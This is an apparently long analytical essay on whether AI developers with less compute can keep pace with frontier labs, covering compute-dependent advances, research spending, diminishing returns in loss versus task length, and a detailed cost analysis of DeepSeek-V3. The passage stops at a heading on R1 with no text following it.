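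Filtering training data seems to favour developers with less compute. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but becomes less useful as compute grows, until a developer does best with no filtering. If that holds for frontier models, small developers gain more from careful filtering than large ones do, so better data could narrow the gap between them even as better architectures widen it.

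### Advances that need compute and advances that don't

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, draws a similar distinction between compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent advances, which help a great deal at high compute but give little benefit, or do harm, at low compute. From published results, the team estimated multipliers of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and classified both as compute-dependent. Layer normalization and rotary position encoding, a newer way of marking word order, had multipliers of about 1.7 and were classified as compute-independent.

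They then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, adding one method at a time. A multiplier below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | The team's classification | Multiplier at about 50M parameters | Multiplier at about 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
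| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

(FlashAttention reorganizes how a chip moves data during training. It hardly changes the number of operations, but it cut training time by about a third for the larger model.)

The compute-dependent methods became less harmful as the model grew, which fits the team's classification. But neither reached a multiplier of 1, so the experiment does not show the large gains that are supposed to appear at scale. The figure of 0.96 for sparse attention is also doubtful, because the same results show a lower final error for sparse attention than for the baseline, which should mean a multiplier above 1.

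Multi-query attention is a poor test of whether efficiency gains favour developers with more compute, because it is mainly meant to speed up a trained model. In the original work, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed barely changed. A measure of training efficiency therefore doesn't capture most of the benefit at any scale.

The results for the compute-independent methods are also a problem for the theory. The methods' combined multiplier fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. This may be noise, since only two sizes were tested and the training runs stopped after 50,000 of a possible 600,000 steps. If the drop is real, these methods help small developers more than large ones.

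The Chicago team also studied DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million hours on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. They credit mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention, and arithmetic at lower precision. They see DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that export controls can't stop a country from building models close to the frontier. In their view, the controls should still slow it down, because the biggest efficiency gains need compute.

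The elevenfold difference in hours exaggerates how much DeepSeek's methods helped, because Llama was an inefficient model to compare against, as Shah suspected in his exchange with Scher. An advance can also require a lot of compute but less than the leader has. Mixture of experts, for example, worked very well for DeepSeek even though its training run was less than a hundredth the size of Grok 4's.

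### Whether a small developer can discover a large advance

Using an innovation and discovering it may take very different amounts of compute. Josephson (2025), who worked on the Chicago study, argued in an Epoch AI essay about it, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. He estimated that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. If he is right about the compute needed to find the largest advances, small developers can find minor improvements but will usually have to wait for others to find the major ones.

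Critics replied that the most important advances in the study first appeared in small experiments. The Chicago team's own figures support this. The two Transformers in Google's 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a single modern chip could repeat the larger run in about a day. An advance that becomes more valuable with scale can still show up in small runs, and researchers can use several of these to predict the result of a large one. OpenAI reported that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute.

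Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised the related objection that few companies can afford frontier-scale experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed as those experiments have become more expensive. Josephson answered that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more than most independent researchers can get. He thinks such experiments are large enough to reveal which ideas will work at full scale.

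The critics are right about the past, at least for the Transformer. But what a small developer can do depends on how reliably small experiments predict large ones, and nobody outside the leading companies can check this for those companies' recent methods. OpenAI had plenty of compute by 2020 standards when it derived the Kaplan rule, but it still drew the wrong conclusion, partly because the models it tested were too small. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation could improve large models while making small ones worse, in which case a developer that ran only small experiments would reject it.

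More compute also makes scale-dependent advances easier to recognize. Forethought gives the example of nobody having invented the Transformer before 2026. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would outperform an LSTM by so much that its value would be obvious, whereas a researcher with little compute might need unusually good judgment to notice it.

Leaders have an advantage even with ideas that work at every scale, because they can test more of them. The Chicago team quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing how researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and then combine those that still work in larger experiments. Dean hopes to automate much of that search, which would turn compute into discoveries even more directly.

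### How much compute goes into experiments

The cost of this search appears in company accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from the other two.

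| Developer and period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480M | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141M | 22.6% | $32M | $109M |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216M | 12.3% | $27M | $189M |

OpenAI spent about 15 to 18 times as much as the two Chinese companies on final training runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else, which includes experiments, synthetic data production, basic research and models the companies never released. Comparing the companies only by their final training runs therefore understates how far apart they are in research.

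The OpenAI share is uncertain. Epoch AI based the $5 billion on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive final run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Combining all the low values gives a cost of $130 million, and combining all the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Final runs could have taken anywhere from a few percent to about a quarter of the research budget, so most of the money went elsewhere in either case.

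A leader's large spending on experiments can support either side of the dispute over how cheaply others can reach the frontier. If a newcomer has to repeat those experiments, reaching the frontier will cost far more than the final training run alone. But Denain and Wu think a competitor could reproduce a leader's results for a fraction of the original cost, because already knowing what works would let it skip most of the experiments.

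If followers skip the search, we would expect them to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without the training runs for Hailuo, its family of video models, though this figure is probably too low because the total still includes Hailuo's research costs. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

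According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a tenth of that goes to experiments, that share would be more than 20 times Z.ai's entire research budget in the table.

### Secrecy and the ways around it

Anyone could use the two changes that explain most of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, published the Chinchilla results in 2022. By the extrapolated figures, a rival training LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute if Google had kept the Transformer secret and nobody else had found it. Amodei's third premise held for these advances because the companies with the most compute chose to publish them.

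OpenAI had stopped describing its best models in detail by the time it released GPT-4, a year after the Chinchilla paper. How quickly followers benefited from new methods in the past may therefore be a poor guide to the present. In the leader-follower model, even half a year of secrecy raises the compute the follower needs.

Secrets still leak when employees change companies, and followers can train on a leader's outputs. Denain and Wu also mention papers, rumours, and attempts to infer from a model's behaviour how a company built it. Even knowing that something is possible lets a research team concentrate on one goal instead of many.

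Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can see its architecture, including how many experts it has and how it handles attention, but not how the developer selected the training data or designed the problems for reinforcement learning. If most recent progress comes from data, as Epoch AI suspects, then developers who study the architecture of a rival's model learn the less valuable part of how it was made.

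### Innovations from developers with few chips

Developers with less compute than the leaders have also produced important methods. Researchers at Zhuiyi, a Chinese start-up, introduced rotary position encoding, which many developers have adopted. FlashAttention came mainly from Stanford. The Chicago study classifies both methods as compute-independent, while Google and OpenAI introduced most of those it classifies as compute-dependent. That pattern fits Josephson's argument, but it rests on a handful of examples, and large companies also employed many of the best researchers, which could also explain it.

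DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample because it has worked on methods that yield gains at large scale. In 2024, it published a mixture-of-experts design that matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute. It also developed the compact attention method used in DeepSeek-V3. In 2025, it published a form of sparse attention that, in its tests, made the forward pass of training up to 9 times faster and the backward pass up to 6 times faster. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem is access to advanced chips, not money, so it had a strong reason to look for ways to save compute.

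A shortage of chips makes efficiency more urgent, but it does not reduce the compute that experiments need. DeepSeek also had plenty of compute by university standards. Its record shows that a developer with far less compute than the leaders can discover scale-dependent methods, but it is little evidence of what a laboratory with a few dozen chips could do.

DeepSeek also published these methods, so the leaders could adopt them at once, while DeepSeek cannot read the leaders' unpublished work in return.

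## Whether diminishing returns erase the advantage of more compute

DeepSeek's shortage of chips would matter less if extra compute eventually brought little improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this will happen. They call models trained on small budgets "meek" and expect them to approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. This is the strongest theoretical case against a lasting lead, because it accepts much of Amodei's account, including his claim that leaders keep spending more.

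### The gap in loss

The argument is about loss, the error in predicting text that pretraining reduces. It falls as effective compute *E* grows:

loss = L₀ + c × E^(−α)

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can always guess the next word. If two developers have the same methods and data, their models can differ only in the second term, the avoidable loss:

gap = c × E_follower^(−α) − c × E_leader^(−α) < c × E_follower^(−α)

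The limit on the right shrinks to zero as the follower's effective compute grows, and it does not depend on the leader's compute. The leader's loss cannot fall below L₀ however fast its compute grows, and the follower's loss is approaching L₀ too. The follower's effective compute grows even on a fixed budget, because chips and methods improve.

Suppose α is 0.15 and the leader always has ten times the follower's effective compute. If the follower's avoidable loss is 1.00, the leader's is 0.71, a gap of 0.29. After both have increased their effective compute a hundredfold, the follower is at 0.50 and the leader at 0.35, so the gap has halved to 0.15. Another hundredfold increase halves it again. But the follower's avoidable loss is always 1.4 times the leader's. Much of the disagreement about diminishing returns is over whether the gap or the ratio matters.

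Gundlach and colleagues use a slightly higher exponent, 0.155, taken from published scaling laws. They assume that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations and better methods multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. The leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, so its spending grows about 3.6-fold. Both developers start with $1,000, which they treat as a leading budget in 2017, and the follower never spends more. The table shows results calculated with their equation.

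| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The gap is widest when the leader's and the follower's losses are falling equally fast. The follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold, so this happens after

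ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years

From then on, the follower's loss falls faster than the leader's. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the paper for general readers, the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have passed.

The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With the much lower value of 0.057 from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, the gap takes about ten years to peak. Other assumptions matter less. For example, the later gap hardly changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years.

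### Closer in loss, further behind in time

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions. By 2027, ten years after the start, the gap in loss is less than half its peak. But the follower's $1,000 model only equals the leading model of early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the follower falls almost six months further behind every year. Both results come from the same curve, because once it is nearly flat, several years of progress make little difference to the loss.

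*Meek Models* is consistent with Amodei's claim that the frontier stays expensive, because a follower would still need as much compute as the leader to match it exactly. But if the paper's argument is right, his claim becomes unimportant, because the difference between the frontier and a cheap model becomes too small to matter.

Gundlach and colleagues support this with a thought experiment. An ideal observer checks how much probability each model gave to every token in a piece of human writing, and stops once it can name the better model with 95 percent confidence. The number of tokens it needs is, on average, about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. At the peak gap of 0.20, it needs about 13 tokens. In year 15 it needs about 80, which is still only a few sentences. A human judge would need far more text, although specialized writing would reveal the better model sooner.

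This calculation also assumes that the follower's methods improve 2.8-fold every year even if it spends nothing on research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that better methods come from experiments, which need compute. In their model, if compute for experiments grows half as fast, methods eventually improve half as fast. Leaders that stopped expanding their compute because of diminishing returns would then slow the followers down too. The gap in loss would still close, but much later.

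### What the available data show

To see whether real models are converging, Gundlach and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. They compared the best model at any price with the best one that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap closed quickly, though the data are sparse.

This comparison covers the cost of using a model. They estimate that a fixed budget for running models can pay for one that is effectively nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger normally takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so a customer with a fixed budget catches up quickly and can eventually run the leading model. This helps customers, but we can infer little from it about the cost of training a rival, because the company with the most expensive model can also train the cheap one.

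For training, they had no compute estimates, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. The results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be either constant or growing. This neither supports nor contradicts the theory, which predicted that models with 7 billion parameters would be furthest behind around 2027. The paper's prediction about training, which matters most for the cost of reaching the frontier, is therefore almost untested.

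MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so if models keep improving, their scores on it must eventually converge, whether or not the cheaper models are catching up at anything else.

### Measures with a limit and measures without one

A year later, all three researchers co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which narrows their original claim. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap on it between a fixed-budget developer and a leader eventually vanishes, and "mighty" if the gap doesn't. Loss is meek because it can't fall below L₀, and benchmark accuracy is also meek.

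A measure without an upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. For measures that grow in a regular way, the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 when compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Almost any unlimited measure that people would bother to track grows faster than that, so the gap remains on those measures.

The same ability can be meek on one measure and mighty on another. Fogelson and colleagues show this for benchmark accuracy with a simple model of how a language model answers a question. Suppose an answer takes *T* tokens, each correct with probability e^(−L), where *L* is the avoidable loss. Then

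accuracy = e^(−L × T)

error rate ≈ L × T, when errors are rare

The error rate therefore falls in proportion to the avoidable loss. Accuracy can't pass 100 percent, but engineers often count reliability in nines, where 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. That count has no limit. With an exponent of 0.155, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.16 of a nine, however reliable the model already is. A leader whose compute advantage keeps growing therefore moves further ahead in nines while its lead in accuracy disappears. (Progress on this scale is slow. Going from two nines to three would take nearly 3 million times as much effective compute.)

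Chess shows that both kinds of measure can be meaningful. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so low-cost programs are as good as any for beating human players, but more compute may still help in beating other programs.

Compute used to run a model follows a similar pattern. If a model can attempt a problem many times and a checker picks out a correct answer, the success rate rises with the number of attempts but can't exceed 100 percent. A user who can afford ten times as many attempts eventually gains almost nothing per problem, but could instead work on ten times as many problems. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much that advantage is worth, because it depends on the market.

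They conclude that cheap models will probably catch up in some areas while the biggest spenders dominate in others, and that analysts should choose a measure based on what people value. The same distinction applies to dangerous abilities. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably help a novice reproduce a known software exploit, small developers will eventually build such a model, and limits on chip exports can only delay them. If the danger depends on finding new flaws faster than defenders can repair them, a country with more compute may keep its advantage.

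### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 98 percent per step, the probability is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A difference of one percentage point per step nearly triples the success rate. The next table shows what happens as both models improve and the follower keeps making twice as many errors.

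| Errors per step (leader / follower) | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 37% / 13% | near 0 / near 0 | 69 / 34 steps |
| 0.1% / 0.2% | 90% / 82% | 37% / 14% | 693 / 346 steps |
| 0.01% / 0.02% | 99% / 98% | 90% / 82% | 6,931 / 3,465 steps |

On 100-step tasks, the leader's advantage falls from 23 percentage points to 9 and then to 1. By then the test is nearly saturated, but the leader still has a clear advantage on 1,000-step tasks. The leader can always complete tasks twice as long, and the difference in length grows from 35 steps to almost 3,500.

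Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving errors takes roughly 90 times as much compute. At that rate, a follower with twice the leader's error rate has about a ninetieth of the leader's compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would err on 1.4 percent of steps when the leader errs on 1 percent, and would complete 24 percent of 100-step tasks, compared with the leader's 37 percent.

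*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the formula behind the last column, ln(success rate) / ln(accuracy per step), and tests whether real models show the same pattern. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to every word, then a series of words, and had to keep a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first step right, so a one-step test would have shown little difference between them, but larger models kept the total correct for much longer.

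In a harder version, models received all the words at once and could reason before answering. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4, and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These large gaps are evidence that short tests can hide a lead, but more training compute doesn't explain all of them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about five times as much compute to train as GPT-5, but Grok 4 could handle less than a fifth as many steps. The quality of the methods must have mattered a great deal, at least on this artificial task.

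The formula also assumes that a model makes errors at a constant rate and never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning made more errors after seeing their own earlier mistakes. The reasoning models they tested did not have this problem.

Longer and more realistic tasks show a different pattern. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which an agent's failure rate falls as the task continues. He had earlier found, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted results from METR well. METR is an organization that tests AI systems, and it measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person.

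This change can increase a leader's advantage. If a follower is twice as likely as the leader to fail at every moment and both failure rates are constant, the longest task the follower completes 50 percent of the time is half as long as the leader's. With the falling rates that Hamilton estimates, it is less than a third as long. Estimates of the longest task a model can complete 99 percent of the time are very uncertain. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

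### Whether compute buys longer tasks

If task length keeps rising with compute, diminishing returns in loss won't erase the leaders' advantage in long tasks. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with models from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were different sizes but were trained with much the same methods, so most of the difference between them came from compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, each tenfold increase multiplied task length by roughly the same factor.

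The line flattened for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. The fit improved when they adjusted for this. But they estimated many of the task lengths from other benchmarks, and they don't consider two model families enough to settle the question. If the flattening is real, returns diminish on long tasks too.

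A rough calculation suggests that loss is a poor guide to progress on long tasks. Effective compute grows 14-fold a year in *Meek Models*. If halving the error rate takes 90 times as much effective compute, the error rate should halve, and the length of the tasks models can complete should double, about every 20 months. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Models improved at long tasks much faster than their ability to predict text would imply, perhaps because developers trained them specifically for such work.

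Fogelson and colleagues use METR's trend to show how a follower can nearly match a leader on tasks of a fixed length while falling far behind in the length of task it can complete. Both start level at GPT-4's release in March 2023, and the follower then moves along the same path at about 55 percent of the leader's speed, as if its budget never grew. Their formulas give the follower a 56 percent success rate on one-hour tasks after four years, compared with 89 percent for the leader. After eight years, the rates are 92 and 99.8 percent, but the longest task the follower completes half the time is 18 hours, compared with more than 1,300 hours for the leader. These figures are illustrative and assume that the seven-month doubling continues unchanged.

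In year eight, a business that needs only one-hour tasks done would have little reason to pay for the leader's model, but one that wants to hand over projects lasting months couldn't use the follower's model.

### When a new kind of training restarts the curve

The loss formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed distribution of human text. Gundlach and colleagues explain the convergence by arguing that only a limited number of skills help with this task, so larger models are left to learn increasingly rare ones. They say they are uncertain whether their argument still holds when models learn from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach things that human text does not contain.

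Each new kind of training starts its own scaling curve, and small developers stay almost level with the leaders only until the leaders spend more. Amodei wrote in early 2025, which he called a "crossover point", that companies were already working to raise spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Suppose reinforcement learning follows the same formula as pretraining, and the leader's spending on it grows a hundredfold each year while the follower's stays flat. The gap then peaks after about two years instead of 3.3 and is about twice as large, equal to half the avoidable error both started with. It then closes again, unless another kind of training arrives first. Amodei dates the period when developers mainly scaled pretraining to 2020–2023 and the turn to reinforcement learning to 2024. If a change like this comes every few years, followers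 may never catch up.

The running-total experiment suggests how much a new training stage can add. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly, it failed at even four steps. R1, which had extra reinforcement learning, could do more than 100. Part of the improvement comes from letting the model write out its working, but R1 had learned to use that working well.

New scaling curves probably flatten too. In some board games, returns to compute shrink as programs approach perfect play. Most commercial work has no obvious equivalent of perfect play, so it is hard to say where reinforcement learning would reach its limit.

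### How much a small gain is worth

The leaders reply that small gains can be worth a great deal. Amodei makes this argument when he compares an undergraduate with a PhD. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

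On the usual capability scales, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount. If each increase doubled a model's value, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would always have a model worth twice as much, and the difference in dollars would grow as both improved. Altman's claim implies that the ratio would grow too. The leader's advantage in dollars can therefore grow even when extra compute brings diminishing returns in capability. But this depends entirely on how value rises with capability, and Altman has an interest in the answer because OpenAI needs investors to pay for larger training runs.

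Fogelson and colleagues think revenue is the most important measure because if it doesn't rise fast enough with compute, leaders will have to slow their spending, and the gap in compute will shrink. Revenue has kept up so far, which supports the view that leaders can keep their advantage. But total revenue also rises when more people adopt AI or when a company improves its products, so we can't tell from it how much customers value a better model.

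A more direct test would track what customers pay for particular kinds of work. Suppose a cheap model becomes almost as reliable as the best one at a task. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about that task, customers should switch to the cheap model and the leader should no longer be able to charge more. If customers keep paying several times as much for the last percentage point of reliability, the small remaining gap is still valuable. Sales records from a service that offers many developers' models could show which happens, provided they separate routine tasks from long ones.

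Developers could also settle much of the technical disagreement by publishing results for models of several sizes, trained with the same current methods, on tasks that take people days or weeks. If the length of the tasks models can complete levels off as compute grows, the case for convergence extends well beyond loss and benchmark scores. If it keeps rising in proportion to compute, a developer with a small budget can eventually match the leaders on any fixed task but will keep falling further behind in the length of the tasks its models can complete.

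## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what they matched and what they cost

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the best-known example of a developer with less compute coming close to the leaders. Amodei argued that V3's cost reduction was in line with the existing trend, and that R1 was cheap because its kind of training was still new. DeepSeek published enough about both models to test these claims.

### What the $5.6 million covers

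DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 54 days, or 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the model's context length took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million. The dollar total is less certain than the hours because it depends on the assumed rate. At $3 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

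DeepSeek's report also gives some idea of the size of the test runs excluded from its cost figure. To justify two design choices, the company describes eight test runs on models with up to 229 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, those eight took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11 percent of V3's training compute, and DeepSeek must have run many others.

It also seems to leave out the training of an internal version of R1, whose worked solutions in mathematics, programming and logic DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. The 5,000 hours can hardly include that training, because the released R1 took 147,000 hours.

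### How DeepSeek saved compute

Most of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. Nearly every layer of V3 contains 256 small sub-networks called experts, plus one that is always active. For each token, the model uses only the 8 of the 256 that suit it best. This works badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, so after every training step DeepSeek made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones slightly more likely.

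The chip-hours fit this explanation. V3 uses about one eleventh as many parameters per token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on a similar amount of text, and its training took about one eleventh of the chip-hours. The match also makes DeepSeek's reported hours believable, because anyone can download V3 and check its parameter count.

DeepSeek also saved time by doing most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Because 8 bits cover only a narrow range, one very large value can force the small ones around it down to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. In trials, the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. V3's total hours fell only in line with its active parameters, so the extra speed probably offset the time spent moving data between experts on different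 machines. That communication took about as long as the computation before DeepSeek found a way to do both at once.

The third method, compressed key-value storage, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. As a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to refer back to. V3 stores a short summary instead and rebuilds the keys and values from it, which reduces storage from 32,768 numbers per token in each layer to 576. This method probably also lowered the cost of training R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write out millions of attempted solutions.

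### How close V3 came

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and compared it with the May version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the October version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 405B from July. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
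| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing in several languages) | 5.8 | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 |

V3 beat Llama on every test in the table. It was far ahead of all three models in mathematics and roughly level with them in general knowledge. It trailed GPT-4o by 13 points in recalling facts, and Sonnet by 6 in science and 9 in repairing software. DeepSeek's own results therefore give some support to Amodei's claim that Sonnet remained well ahead in real-world programming, although V3 did slightly better than Sonnet on Aider-Polyglot.

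On a Chinese olympiad held after V3's training data ends, V3 scored 43 percent, compared with 13 for Sonnet and 11 for GPT-4o, so its lead in mathematics probably did not come from leaked questions. But the R1 solutions used in V3's post-training may explain a good part of the lead. When DeepSeek added R1 solutions to an older model's training, the model's score on another mathematics test rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent. Neither GPT-4o nor Sonnet is a reasoning model, so V3's mathematics scores partly reflect a newer kind of training.

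### Whether V3's cost was on trend

Amodei summed V3 up as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal lower cost. To show that this was normal, he reasoned as follows:

1. Costs fall about fourfold a year, so by January 2025 a model as good as Sonnet or GPT-4o should cost 3 to 4 times less to train than they did.
2. V3 is weaker than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of its quality would have needed only half their compute anyway.
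3. Multiplying the two, V3 would be on trend if it cost about 8 times less.

He then said that V3 was on trend at best, because Sonnet had cost only "a few $10M's". For V3, at $5.6 million, to be eight times cheaper, Sonnet would have to have cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper.

Few of these inputs are public.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's training cost | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's word, partly checkable from the model's size |
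| Sonnet's training cost | A few tens of millions of dollars | Amodei's word |
| Date of Sonnet's training | 9 to 12 months before the essay | Amodei's word |
| Yearly fall in cost | About 4 times | Amodei's guess, within the range of published estimates |
| V3's weakness | About 2 times | Amodei's judgment |

The calculation is also slightly unfair to DeepSeek because it overstates the expected fall in cost. If V3 came 7 to 10 months after Sonnet, a fourfold yearly trend predicts that costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, not 3 to 4. Doubling that gives 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, which fits "a few $10M's" well.

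The factor of 2 for V3's weakness matters most. Amodei considered it generous to V3, which may be true for programming. But V3 was better than Sonnet at mathematics, and someone who judged the two models equal overall would drop the factor. V3 would then have cost less than the trend predicts, unless Sonnet cost less than about $18 million. So people who agree on every cost can still disagree about whether V3 was a breakthrough if they weigh mathematics and programming differently.

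V3 looks better in comparisons that don't depend on Anthropic's figures. It took 11 times fewer chip-hours than Llama 3.1 405B, which was five months older and mostly weaker. A fourfold yearly reduction would predict only a 1.8-fold drop over those five months, though Llama was an easy model to beat.

GPT-4 gives another rough check. Sam Altman said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI much more than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. If he meant GPT-4, V3, released 21 months later, cost at least 18 times less. The trend predicts an 11-fold drop over that period, and V3 was also a better model. However, Altman may have counted more than the final training run. On this evidence, V3's cost was between on trend and a few times lower.

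### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

Estimates of what DeepSeek spent as a company are much less reliable than the $5.58 million figure for V3's final run. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called that figure "misleading" because it omits research and experiments. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The highest of these can't be for the final run alone, because $300 million at $2 an hour would buy 150 million chip-hours, more than 50 times what DeepSeek reported and far more than a model of V3's size could plausibly use on 14.8 trillion tokens.

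RAND says DeepSeek had Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, bought before the export controls, and implies that the company has invested over $500 million in chips. Amodei cited reports he could not confirm that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. On that basis, he judged its total spending "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies, and guessed that they had only two or three times as many chips.

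That guess looks too low for the largest of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s, the standard Hopper chip, at the end of 2024. Even if DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, as reported, that was only about an eighth as much. In the simple leader-follower model, with shared methods and efficiency tripling each year, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute is about nine months behind. This is consistent with Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months, though a developer's stock of chips is only a rough proxy for its training compute.

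So DeepSeek had spent far more than $6 million and still trailed OpenAI. A newcomer would have needed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of good chips to repeat its success. According to RAND, the H800 matched the performance of the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. The American government banned sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023. The H20, which Nvidia could still sell there when RAND wrote, has 6.7 times less computing performance than an H100. Pretraining V3 on 2,048 H20s instead of H800s would have taken about a year rather than 54 days.

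### What R1 added

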